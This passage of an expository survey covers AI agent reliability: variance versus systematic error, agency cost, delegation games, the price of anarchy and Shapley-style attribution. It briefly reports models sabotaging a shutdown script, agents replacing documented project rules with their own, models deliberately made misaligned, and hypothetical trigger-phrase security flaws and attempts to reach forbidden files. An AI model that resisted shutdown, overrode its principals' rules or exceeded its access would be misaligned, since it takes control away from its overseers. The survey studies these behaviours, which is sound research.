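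This undermines the claim that larger models behave less consistently. The original ratio can still be useful to someone who wants to know whether the remaining failures would recur on another attempt. The four alternatives tend to fall as accuracy rises, because a model that always answers correctly has no variation in its answers. They therefore show that overall variation declined, not that the remaining errors became more systematic.

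The relationship between accuracy and the ratio doesn't explain the trend with reasoning length as easily. Accuracy falls on questions that require longer reasoning. This would lower the ratio if accuracy were the only influence, but the ratio rises. Models probably do answer such questions less consistently, whatever the cause.

### Ambiguity and indifference

Even a perfectly coherent agent may vary its answers. Graham and colleagues identify two reasons. The question may have several reasonable readings (*ambiguity*), or the agent may have no strong preference between the options (*indifference*).

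One cited example of ambiguity is a study in which models told to finish some problems and also to allow a shutdown often sabotaged the shutdown script. This behaviour, which looked like self-preservation, largely disappeared in later work when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority. The cited example of indifference comes from research in which models had to choose between saving the lives of people from different countries. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

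Variance in an agent's behaviour is a loss only relative to an objective that penalizes it. In the umbrella example, both actions have the same value when the probability of rain is exactly one third, so an agent can choose between them by tossing a coin without losing value. In matching pennies, the safest strategy is to choose at random.

To reduce both effects, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear-cut answers, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They sampled each model 20 times per question, and another AI model grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold positions from two different groups. They calculated the entropy of the groups, $H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the fraction of answers in group $k$. The effective number of positions is $e^H$, which is 1 if all 20 answers agree, about 1.22 if one differs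 from the rest, and 2 if they split evenly into two groups.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the more recent Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, held about 1.06 positions on average. Results were very different for models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned by further training on narrow data. One trained to write insecure code held about 2.4 positions. Asked to describe itself 20 times, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original model gave the same one each time. The training had also reduced its mathematical ability, so its inconsistency may partly reflect general damage, but other altered models were inconsistent without such a loss.

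These results suggest that ambiguity and indifference may explain some of the variation in earlier studies, though the tests are too different to show how much. The researchers could not independently confirm that a question was clear or that a model cared about the answer, and their idea of a clear-cut answer may match what companies train models to say. Because the new test scores consistency, a model that always gave the same dangerous advice would get a perfect score.

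Graham and colleagues also checked whether apparently random variation was a response to the wording of the prompt. They asked 20 questions in three ways each, for example neutrally, with the promise of a tip and with a threat. If $G$ is the group an answer belongs to and $V$ is the wording, the total spread splits exactly:

$$H(G)=\underbrace{I(G;V)}_{\text{between wordings}}+\underbrace{H(G\mid V)}_{\text{within a wording}}.$$

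Suppose a model always answers yes to two of the three wordings and always no to the third. The total spread is 0.64, all of it from differences between wordings. If the model instead says yes two thirds of the time whatever the wording, the total is the same but all of it comes from variation within each wording. In the experiment, models with appreciable spread varied several times as much within a wording as between wordings.

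The distinction matters for any measure that averages over different prompts. A model that always inserts a security flaw when the prompt contains a certain phrase errs systematically, but an analyst who mixes prompts with and without the phrase would record part of that error as variance.

### Random or goal-directed?

Other studies of agents have also found both systematic and inconsistent failures. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs by models from 11 families and found that the models failed some tasks every time and others only on some runs. On the tasks they failed only sometimes, agents often drifted away from the sequence of tool uses that usually led to success. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that clearer instructions made agents more reliable, but that they could still behave inconsistently on well-specified tasks. Ambiguity therefore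 seems to explain only part of the variation.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined 100 failed episodes from twelve models. In a quarter of the episodes, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own and defended it over several submissions. These agents were consistent within an episode, but that doesn't show they would choose the same rule in a new run.

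The evidence suggests that many failures of recent models vary between attempts, especially on tasks that require long reasoning or many actions. Developers can prevent some of these failures by running the model several times and combining or checking the results. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that models become less consistent as they become more capable, and it gives little reason to expect the worst failures of much more capable systems to be random.

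It also can't show whether failures are goal-directed, because consistency and goal-directedness are different properties. A model that always names the wrong capital city has a large bias but need not have a goal. An agent that tries a different route to the same forbidden file on each attempt may have high variance in its actions while pursuing one goal. As with the two assistants who bought apples, telling these cases apart requires changing the circumstances, for example by blocking one route to the file.

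## Agents acting for others

People often delegate to an agent, such as a manager, a broker or an AI assistant. The person who delegates is the *principal*, and the principal's objective is the one that matters, even if the agent has a different one. When several principals each have an agent, value can also be lost through the way the agents interact, however well each agent serves its own principal.

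### Agency cost

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, divide the cost of delegating into three parts:

- *Monitoring cost* is what the principal spends on observing and controlling the agent, for example through audits, budget limits and operating rules.
- *Bonding cost* is what the agent spends to guarantee that it won't harm the principal, or that it will pay compensation if it does.
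- *Residual loss* is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would be best for the principal.

*Agency cost* is the sum of the three terms. Suppose a shop would earn 100 under a manager who always did what was best for the owner, and the owner can supervise the actual manager in three ways.

| Supervision | Monitoring | Bonding | Residual loss | Agency cost |
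|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Yearly audit | 8 | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| Constant supervision | 20 | 2 | 6 | 28 |

The terms add up exactly to the total by definition, but the owner can't reduce one while the others stay fixed. For example, constant supervision halves the residual loss left by the audit but raises the total by 6. Jensen and Meckling therefore define the residual loss as the loss that remains at the best levels of monitoring and bonding, which is 12 here.

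Agency cost is measured against a perfect agent who needs no supervision, which Jensen and Meckling say is generally impossible to get. A large agency cost is therefore not an argument against delegating. The shop yields 78 with the audit, but it might earn only 60 if the owner ran it alone.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this sum to AI agents. It argues that incentive pay can't improve their behaviour because they have no interests of their own, which leaves human review and built-in restrictions. Allowing an agent to take more kinds of action lowers the monitoring cost, because people review less, but raises the residual loss, because more can go wrong. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that monitoring will be expensive if agents work at superhuman speed and scale.

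Even if AI agents have no interests, they can pursue the wrong objective, as a model does when it learns to exploit a flawed reward. Residual loss combines the damage from wrong objectives, the damage from mistakes, and the losses that arise between agents.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates these sources of loss. In a *delegation game*, each of several principals has one agent, and only the agents act. Each outcome gives each agent and each principal its own payoff.

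In the main example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car's payoff is 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront road. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront road. The cars' payoffs reflect the speed and comfort of the journey, and they differ from the passengers' payoffs.

| First car | Second car | Cars' payoffs | Cars' average | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' average |
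|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Here each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, since it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other car takes the autobahn and 6 instead of 0 if the other car doesn't. The only equilibrium is therefore for both cars to take the autobahn.

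Consider the cars' payoffs first. The *ideal welfare* is the average if every agent could get its favourite outcome at once, which is 6. The *maximal welfare* is the highest average that any actual outcome gives, which is 4. Self-interested play gives 3. Telescoping through these values gives

$$6-3=\underbrace{(6-4)}_{\text{conflicting aims}}+\underbrace{(4-3)}_{\text{failed cooperation}}=2+1.$$

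The cars lose 2 because they can't both have the autobahn to themselves, and cooperation couldn't recover that loss. They could recover the other 1 by agreeing that one of them takes the beachfront. Only this second loss is *welfare regret*, the maximal average payoff minus the actual average payoff. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) uses a similar measure for total payoffs, summed over repeated episodes.

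In other games, nearly all of the gap comes from failed cooperation. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Each player gains by undercutting the other by one, so in equilibrium both name 2 and get 2, although they would each get 100 if both named 100. The ideal welfare is 101, so the gap is 99, and failed cooperation accounts for 98 of it. Sourbut and colleagues use a version of this game to show that agents with almost identical preferences can still lose almost everything.

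### Four measures

The passengers' welfare regret at the equilibrium is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, compared with 1 for the cars. To explain the passengers' regret, Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each between 0 and 1.

*Individual alignment* measures how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's. Adding a constant to someone's payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change their preferences, so the calculation first puts both sets of payoffs on a common scale. The first car's payoffs run from 0 to 6 and its passenger's from 2 to 4, so both have a midpoint of 3. Subtracting the midpoint and dividing by the largest remaining distance from zero gives 0, 1, −1/3 and −1 for the car, and −1, 0, 1 and 0 for the passenger. The largest difference is 4/3, on the outcome that the passenger likes best. Alignment is 1 minus half this difference, which is 1/3. The second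 car's alignment with its passenger is 5/6. (This way of measuring distance keeps the arithmetic simple, but Sourbut and colleagues generally require one under which only exactly opposite preferences score 0.)

*Individual capability* is the share of the range between its worst and best attainable results that an agent achieves, given what the others do. A car that takes the autobahn 90% of the time has a capability of 0.9, since the autobahn is its best choice and the beachfront is its worst. The distinction between individual alignment and individual capability resembles the one between motivation and competence in a single agent.

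*Collective alignment* measures how close the agents' preferences are to those of a hypothetical agent that cares only about their total payoff. It is 1/3 for the two cars.

*Collective capability* is the fraction of the gap between the worst equilibrium's welfare and the maximal welfare that the agents close by working together. It is 0 if both cars take the autobahn and 0.5 if their average welfare is 3.5. The definition covers any method of cooperating, such as communication, binding commitments or social norms.

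The measures can occur in any combination. In particular, agents that are individually rational and perfectly aligned with their principals can still fail them by cooperating poorly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such agents will both defect, leaving both principals worse off than if the agents had cooperated.

### A bound on the principals' regret

The main theorem relates three of the measures to the principals' welfare regret. A hat marks the principals' payoffs, $\sigma$ is what the agents do, and $n$ is the number of principals:

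$$\hat w_\star-\hat w(\sigma)\le\underbrace{\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i\hat m_i(1-\mathrm{IA}_i)}_{\text{misalignment}}+\underbrace{r^*(w_0-w_\epsilon)}_{\text{irrationality}}+\underbrace{r^*(1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star-w_0)}_{\text{failed cooperation}}+\underbrace{R(\sigma)}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

- **Misalignment.** $\mathrm{IA}_i$ is the alignment of agent $i$, and $\hat m_i$ is the scale of its principal's payoffs, so misalignment counts for more when the principal has more at stake. $K$ is a constant that depends on how the analyst measures distance, and it equals 1 here. The agents' preferences may both overrate the outcome they choose and underrate the best one, so the bound allows for the largest possible error on each.
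- **Irrationality.** $w_0$ is the agents' welfare in their worst equilibrium, and $w_\epsilon$ is the lowest welfare they could get given their individual capabilities.
- **Failed cooperation.** $\mathrm{CC}$ is collective capability and $w_\star$ is the agents' maximal welfare, so this term is the part of the gap that the agents fail to close. The factor $r^*$ converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs.
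- **Remainder.** $R(\sigma)$ corrects for using a single conversion factor when the right one differs between pairs of agents and principals. It disappears if the right factor is the same for every pair. With a suitable $r^*$, it also disappears if all the agents have the same preferences.

For the cars, the scales are 3 and 3, and for the passengers they are 1 and 3. The conversion factors are therefore 1/3 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Taking $r^*=2/3$, the ratio of the totals, gives these terms when both cars take the autobahn:

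| Term | Size |
|---|---|
| Misalignment | 2 × (1 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/6) = 2.33 |
| Irrationality | 0 |
| Failed cooperation | 2/3 × 1 = 0.67 |
| Remainder | 0.67 |
| Upper bound | 3.67 |
| Passengers' actual regret | 2.50 |

This is an upper bound, not a decomposition of the 2.5. It is uninformative here because the passengers' worst outcome averages 1.5, so their regret can never exceed 3.5. The terms also don't show how much regret a repair would remove. If the first car adopted its passenger's preferences, it would take the beachfront whenever the second car was on the autobahn. The passengers would then average 5 and have no regret, even though the cars would be no better at cooperating.

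The irrationality term is often small. If each car tosses a coin, its individual capability is 0.5 and the cars average 2.75, so the term is 0.25 before conversion. If each car takes the beachfront by mistake 10% of the time, the cars do slightly better than in equilibrium because they meet on the autobahn less often. But Sourbut and colleagues prove that small errors can cause very large losses. Suppose two agents get 100 each if both choose A, which is always the best choice. If an agent's partner chooses B, the agent gets only 1 by choosing A, 0.9 by choosing B and 0 by choosing C. If both choose B, each gets 0.9 instead of 100, even though that is 90% of the most it could get given its partner's choice.

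Collective alignment ($\mathrm{CA}$) gives a separate bound on how far the ideal welfare can exceed the maximal welfare. The gap is at most $\frac{K}{n}\sum_i m_i(1-\mathrm{CA})$, where $m_i$ is the scale of agent $i$'s payoffs. For the cars, the bound is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which exactly equals the loss from conflicting aims. The same bound applies to the principals, who are the passengers. Their collective alignment of 0.625 allows a gap of up to 0.75, but their actual gap is zero because they have the same favourite outcome.

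### Why perfect agents can still choose the wrong outcome

Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect alignment and perfect capability, both individual and collective, guarantee only a *Pareto-optimal* outcome, meaning that no change can make one principal better off without making another worse off. Such an outcome may still fall short of the principals' maximal welfare.

Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. A morning slot is worth 10 to Ana and 2 to Ben, and an afternoon slot is worth 4 to Ana and 5 to Ben. The morning has the higher average, 6 compared with 4.5. Ana's assistant uses Ana's own numbers, while Ben's assistant multiplies Ben's by ten. Both assistants are perfectly aligned, because multiplying by ten leaves Ben's preferences unchanged. But when they maximize the average of the numbers they use, they choose the afternoon, which scores (4 + 50)/2 = 27, over the morning,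 which scores (10 + 20)/2 = 15. The principals lose 1.5 on average. The first three terms of the theorem are zero, so only the remainder covers this loss.

The scale of an agent's payoffs makes no difference when it decides alone, but agents that cooperate need some way to trade one principal's gain against another's loss. For AI agents, it may be unclear what this scale means. Sourbut and colleagues reply that nearly every Pareto-optimal compromise maximizes some weighted average of the payoffs, so the way agents compromise implies a set of weights. The principals' instructions or the exchange rates between goods might determine these weights, which may or may not be fair.

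### Tests on random games

Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory on artificial games. They varied one measure while holding the others at 0.9, and at each setting they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in such small games. The same relationships held when the other measures were fixed at lower values and in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, although the bounds were looser in the larger games.

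The researchers calculated which outcomes of these games matched a given level of capability and averaged the principals' payoffs over them. The results check the mathematics and show how loose the bounds typically are, but they aren't evidence about how actual AI systems cooperate, because no agent learned or played the games.

The researchers also estimated the measures from samples of outcomes and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. Estimating alignment only requires comparing the agents' and principals' payoffs on the sampled outcomes. But capability depends on what the agents could have achieved, and they may never try the better alternatives. Even with unlimited observations of the agents acting both alone and together, the method gives only upper limits on capability.

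### The price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy*, an older measure of failed cooperation, compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome as a ratio rather than a difference. For the cars it is 3/4, so selfish play preserves 75% of the maximum welfare. When researchers measure losses instead of payoffs, the ratio is at least 1 and a lower ratio is better.

The difference $w_\star-w_0$ in the theorem is the additive counterpart of this ratio. The two can give different impressions. Adding 10 to every car's payoff doesn't change any decision and leaves the difference at 1, but it raises the ratio to 13/14, or 93%. Multiplying every payoff by 10 leaves the ratio at 75% but raises the difference to 10. Neither measure shows whether the agents' payoffs reflect what their principals want.

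*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which AI agents bid to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers the prompt and collects a reward that depends on the answer's quality. Agents bid less than the prompt is worth to them to make a profit, so the prompt can go to an agent that values it less than another does. For example, if an agent that values the prompt at 10 bids 7 and one that values it at 8 bids 7.5, the second wins and the market loses 2 in value.

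Earlier work had shown that such auctions always preserve at least 63% of the maximal welfare in equilibrium. Trivedi and colleagues prove that competition raises this guarantee. If at least two agents always value the prompt at half the average top value or more, the guarantee is 82%. If agents reach 90% of the average top value on at least 90% of prompts, rather than on all of them, the guarantee is still about 63% with two such agents, but rises to 74% with four and 84% with 16. In simulations based on a dataset of language models' answers, the losses were often much smaller than the 37% that the general guarantee allows.

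The worst-case loss is therefore a poor estimate of the actual loss in these simulated markets. But the analysis measures welfare as the agents' rewards minus their costs and assumes that users value an answer at exactly what they pay for it. If the reward is a bad proxy for what users want, a market could preserve nearly all of this welfare and still serve them badly.

Calculating the price of anarchy is intractable for games in general, because it requires finding both the best outcome and the worst equilibrium. In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) derive an upper bound on a local version of the price of anarchy, and agents can estimate this bound while they learn. Each agent uses the estimate to adjust how much weight it gives to the other agents' losses. This improved results for each agent and for the group in several tests, including a prisoner's dilemma and a traffic network.

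If each of the two cars cares equally about both payoffs, both value every outcome at their average. Taking different roads then becomes an equilibrium, with a welfare of 4. The cars still have to coordinate, because there is also a worse equilibrium in which each takes the autobahn 80% of the time and they average 3.2. The loss of 2 from conflicting aims disappears, but only because the ideal falls from 6 to 4. Sharing payoffs can recover at most the 1 point of welfare regret.

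### Whether to delegate at all

A principal deciding whether to use an agent has to compare it with acting alone, not with a perfect agent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice for one principal and one agent. It starts with an agent that differs from the principal only in its beliefs, then lets its values differ too, and finally gives it a wider *reach*, meaning access to decisions the principal could not face alone.

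The differences between successive stages form a telescoping sum. Suppose an investor would earn 4% alone. An adviser with better forecasts and the investor's own goals would earn 7%. The actual adviser prefers funds that pay a commission, which reduces the return to 5%, but can also buy funds that are closed to the investor, which raises it to 6%. Delegating therefore adds 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 percentage points, so the investor does better by hiring the adviser despite the misalignment.

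Suppose the principal believes two states, a and b, are equally likely. The agent gives a probability of 0.8 to a when a is true, and 0.9 to b when b is true. A correct guess about the state scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. The principal would average 0, while the agent always guesses correctly and scores 1.

Being willing to delegate *every* possible decision requires much more. Earlier work by Dorst and colleagues shows that the principal must *totally trust* the agent. This means that, for any quantity and any threshold, if the principal learns that the agent's estimate is at least the threshold, the principal must then expect the quantity to be at least the threshold too.

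Delegating a limited set of decisions requires less of the agent than delegating every decision. Suppose a bet pays one dollar if it rains, and the principal puts the chance of rain at 50%. The agent is far too cautious, and says 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. If the bet costs 50 cents, the agent buys it only when it will rain, which gains 25 cents on average. At any other price, delegating is at least as good as the principal choosing without the forecast. But if the bet costs 90 cents, the agent is more useful as an adviser than as a delegate. The agent would never buy the bet, while a principal who heard the forecast and knew about the agent's caution would buy it whenever it was going to rain and gain 5 cents on average.

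When the agent's values may also differ from the principal's, Herrmann and colleagues prove that delegating every decision requires nearly perfect alignment. The agent must share every preference between actions that the principal would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and values. The theorem assumes a sufficiently rich set of actions and an agent that is certain of its own beliefs and values. For a narrower range of decisions, better information can outweigh misalignment, as it does for the investor.

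**Reach.** Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and both open a box if its average payoff is at least zero. An unopened box pays nothing. Alice faces the first three boxes below equally often, and Bob faces all five equally often.

| Box | Equally likely payoffs | Average | Choice | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Open | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Open | Both |
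| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Open | Bob |

Alice averages 0.67 per box and Bob averages 1.9, so Alice should delegate to Bob even for a fee of 1 per box. An agent's wider reach can also make delegation worse. For example, an AI agent might be able to manipulate people, or might enter high-stakes negotiations that the principal would never have faced.

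Herrmann and colleagues calculate the expected loss from opening boxes that turn out badly and leaving boxes that would have turned out well. This loss is 2.56 for Alice and 1.53 for Bob, and it equals the gap between each one's expected result and that of someone who knows what is in every box. Alice and Bob face different boxes, so their gaps are measured against different benchmarks, and a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better choice. Herrmann and colleagues therefore subtract the gains from boxes opened correctly, which gives scores of −0.11 for Alice and −1.57 for Bob, where lower is better.

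This score can still mislead because it penalizes a missed gain even when leaving a box closed was the right decision. Suppose an agent faces two boxes equally often. One always pays 1, and the other is equally likely to pay 9 or −10, so the agent opens only the first. The agent earns 0.5 on average but scores 1.75, which is worse than the score of 0 for a principal who faces no boxes and earns nothing. Comparing expected payoffs avoids this problem.

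All three stages assume that the principal can put probabilities on the agent's beliefs, values and reach. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could instead learn from experience, treating delegating and acting alone as two options in a bandit problem. In their preliminary simulations, a standard bandit algorithm converged on the better option. They point out that this works for recurring, low-stakes decisions, but that trial and error is a poor way to find out whether an agent can be trusted with an irreversible one.

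## When loss terms interact

The parts of an agency cost depend on one another, and the components of a single agent can too. If a robot has a wrong map and plans badly, perfecting only one of the two helps little, so the loss from either component depends on the state of the other.

### Replacing one component at a time

Engineers often attribute a gap to components through a *replacement experiment*. They swap one component for an ideal version, leave the rest alone, measure the gain, and repeat this for the other components. Suppose an agent scores 40, and ideal perception and ideal planning give these scores:

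| | Actual planning | Ideal planning |
|---|---|---|
| Actual perception | 40 | 45 |
| Ideal perception | 50 | 100 |

The agent scores 40 and the comparator, which has both ideal components, scores 100, so the gap is 60. Replacing perception first gives scores of 40, 50 and 100, which attributes 10 points to perception and 50 to planning. Replacing planning first gives 40, 45 and 100, which attributes 5 points to planning and 55 to perception. In both decompositions, the terms sum exactly to the gap.

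Let $v_0$ be the agent's actual score, $v_1$ its score with ideal perception, $v_2$ its score with ideal planning and $v_{12}$ its score with both. Then

$$v_{12}-v_0=\underbrace{(v_1-v_0)}_{\text{perception alone}}+\underbrace{(v_2-v_0)}_{\text{planning alone}}+\underbrace{(v_{12}-v_1-v_2+v_0)}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

Replacing both perception and planning gains 60, which is the sum of 10 from replacing perception alone, 5 from replacing planning alone, and an *interaction* of 45. The interaction is the extra gain from one replacement when the other is already in place. Perception then adds 55 instead of 10, and planning adds 50 instead of 5.

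An interaction is negative when the benefits of two components partly overlap. For Pei and colleagues' note-writing agents, the interaction between facts and advice was −0.073. The two forms of the performance difference lemma assign different losses to individual steps because they correct those steps in opposite orders.

### Dividing the interaction

The *Shapley value* averages each component's gain over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group of players. Perception's share is (10 + 55)/2 = 32.5 and planning's is (5 + 50)/2 = 27.5, which add up to 60. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

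- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole gap.
- **Symmetry:** two components get equal shares if they add the same amount to every combination of the others.
- **Null component:** a component that never changes the score gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the score is the sum of two scores, each component's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

In the example, the agent gains 10 points whenever perception is ideal, 5 whenever planning is ideal, and another 45 only when both are. Additivity allows these three amounts to be divided separately. Planning has no effect on the 10 points, so they all go to perception, and the 5 points likewise go to planning. The two components play identical roles in producing the 45, so symmetry gives each 22.5. Perception's total is therefore 10 + 22.5 = 32.5, and planning's is 5 + 22.5 = 27.5. The equal split of the 45 is a fairness rule that no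 measurement of the agent could confirm or refute.

With a set $N$ of $n$ components, the share of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the score when the components in $S$ are ideal. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the components in $S$ come before $i$. An exact calculation requires the score of every combination, which means 4 combinations for two components, 16 for four, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for 20. Sampling some of the orders at random takes less work but gives only an estimate.

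A more serious objection is that an average over orders may not match the effect of any actual repair. Perfecting the agent's perception gains 10 points with its current planning and 55 with perfect planning, so the average of 32.5 matches neither gain.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, calculated Shapley shares for agents with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They tested all 16 combinations of a weak and a stronger language model across the four modules. With the weak model in every module, the agent solved 21.6% of algebra problems. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for planning alone lowered this to 18.4%, which they mistakenly describe as an improvement. Using it for both planning and action raised the figure to 63.2%. Yet across all the mathematics tests, which also covered geometry, planning had a positive share of 3.8 points.

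The shares were still useful for choosing modules. Yang and colleagues built agents by taking each module from the model with the highest share for it. These agents beat every single-model agent on four of seven tests and matched the best one on two, but in mathematics the combined agent scored 83.8%, while an agent that used Qwen2.5 throughout scored 86.6%. Because the replacement modules were stronger but not ideal, the shares describe the difference between two models rather than the distance from the best possible agent.

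Shares can also understate the effect of a repair. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports results for all 32 combinations of five optional components in an agent built on a small language model. On a test of school mathematics, planning had a share of −0.057, but removing it from the full agent raised accuracy from 0.24 to 0.42. That gain of 0.18 is about three times the size of the share, although each accuracy is uncertain by about 0.1 because the test had 100 questions.

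### Wage gaps and the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

Economists face the same problem when they explain differences in pay. In 1973, Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a method that splits the difference in average pay between two groups. One part comes from differences in characteristics such as experience, and the other comes from differences in how much employers pay for those characteristics. With a single characteristic, let $X$ be a group's average experience and $\beta$ its pay for each year of experience. Then

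$$X_A\beta_A-X_B\beta_B=\underbrace{(X_A-X_B)\beta_B}_{\text{experience}}+\underbrace{X_B(\beta_A-\beta_B)}_{\text{pay rates}}+\underbrace{(X_A-X_B)(\beta_A-\beta_B)}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

Suppose members of group A average 12 years of experience and earn $3 an hour for each year, while members of group B average 8 years and earn $2 for each. Average pay is then $36 an hour in group A and $16 in group B. Of the $20 gap, $8 comes from the difference in experience, $8 from the difference in rates, and $4 from the interaction between them. Many studies report only two terms, so they have to include the interaction in one of them. Experience explains $8 of the gap (40%) if the analyst values the extra years at group B's rate, and $12 (60%) at group A's. Averaging the two figures gives $10.

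An engineer can build an agent with ideal perception and ordinary planning and test it. But nobody can observe what group B would have earned at group A's rates, so economists estimate this with a statistical model. They have to assume, for example, that pay rates would stay the same if group B gained more experience. The pay-rate term may also include differences between the groups that the analyst didn't measure, so it doesn't necessarily measure discrimination.

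### Giving agents ideal information

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, ran replacement experiments on language-model agents that fix problems in real software. They used 1,243 tasks with known solutions and extracted five kinds of information that an agent would normally have to find for itself:

- reproduction tests, which fail before the repair and must pass after it
- regression tests, which pass before the repair and must still pass after it
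- the edit location, meaning the code that needs to change
- the execution context, meaning code that calls the faulty code or that the faulty code calls
- API usage, meaning the functions that the correct repair uses

The researchers added this information to the agent's instructions and told the agent to trust it. On bug-fixing tasks, agents succeeded 23.2% of the time without help. Adding one kind of information at a time raised success by 44.1 percentage points for reproduction tests, 16.6 for execution context, 14.5 for API usage, 13.9 for edit location and 6.0 for regression tests. These gains sum to 95.1 points, but the agents could have gained at most 76.8, so the benefits must overlap. With all five kinds of information, success was at least 97% in each of the four pairings of model and benchmark tested.

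Some kinds of information were much more useful together. The next table shows success rates for GPT-5 on 220 difficult Python tasks when it had two of the five kinds:

| Other information | With regression tests | With edit location | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction tests | 56.8% | 80.0% | 23.2 |
| API usage | 38.2% | 48.2% | 10.0 |
| Execution context | 31.8% | 34.1% | 2.3 |

Knowing the edit location helped more than having regression tests, and the gap was ten times as large when the agent also had reproduction tests as when it also had execution context. Li and colleagues suggest that test results help the agent work out how to change the code at that location. Execution context probably overlaps with the edit location, because it already points to the relevant part of the program.

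The large gain from reproduction tests calls for some caution, because the same tests determine whether a repair counts as successful. The researchers examined 50 of the agents' repairs and found no case of an agent cheating the tests. They also had a stronger model find each kind of information and gave its findings to a weaker model. Reproduction tests raised the weaker model's success rate by 19 to 28 points across four sets of 100 tasks, compared with 2 to 4 points for regression tests. This suggests that agents can get much of the benefit without access to the solution.

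*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) tests customer-support agents that guide a simulated user through repairing a phone connection. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks. Letting the agent operate the phone itself, without a user, raised success by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. Giving the agents the correct sequence of actions also helped both models. The paper doesn't report a condition that combines these two changes, so its results don't show how guiding a user interacts with planning. They do show another interaction, in which more detailed written procedures helped slightly in the ordinary condition and when there was no user, but lowered success when the agent already had the correct sequence.

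### When one component hides another

Replacing a component with a better one can produce no gain because a later component fails to use the improvement. *Omni-Decision* (2026) reports an example from an agent that uses one model for perception and another for planning. With its best planner and best perception model, the agent scored 81.39%. With a good planner, substituting weaker perception models lowered the score by up to 22.5 points. With the weakest planner, the agent scored 14.72% with the best perception model and 13.89% with a weak one. A developer who started from the weakest version would conclude that perception hardly mattered.

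Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, studied this problem in an agent that manages a simulated investment portfolio and contains no language model. The agent estimates whether the market is in a good period or a crisis, generates scenarios of future returns, and then chooses investments. Alzahrani measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility. Giving the scenario generator the true state of the market changed the ratio by 0.041 ± 0.153, which is not a detectable gain.

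However, the agent's own estimates of the market were poor. The generator preserved only 29% of the difference in average returns between good periods and crises, so better estimates could hardly have improved the decisions. Bypassing the generator raised the ratio from 0.47 to 1.14. Alzahrani therefore recommends treating a replacement that yields no improvement as inconclusive whenever a later component could have hidden its effect.

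The value of an ideal component also depends on the actions available. Perfect knowledge of the market was worth 0.07 ± 0.08 to an investor who could only switch between two portfolios, and 0.28 ± 0.08 to one who could hold a different portfolio for each state of the market.

Interactions are harder to measure than single gains because they combine four scores rather than two. If each score has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the standard error is 2.8 points for a single gain and 4 for an interaction. Alzahrani found that correcting two of the generator's outputs gained 0.020 and 0.079 separately but 0.221 together. The interaction was therefore 0.122, more than half of the joint gain, but its margin of error was about 0.18 with six simulated runs, so it could be zero.

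Ideal planners can be misleading for the same reason. *Alpha* (2026) compares a language-model planner with a scripted ideal one in 75 matched pairs of robot tasks. The ideal planner succeeded 64% of the time and the language model 44%, but the whole difference came from 15 pairs in which the researchers had corrupted the planner's output. In the other 60 pairs, the two planners succeeded or failed together. *Alpha*'s conclusion that the language model has no reasoning deficit under physical disturbances is too strong, because 27 of those 60 tasks failed even with the ideal planner and so could not have revealed a planning error.

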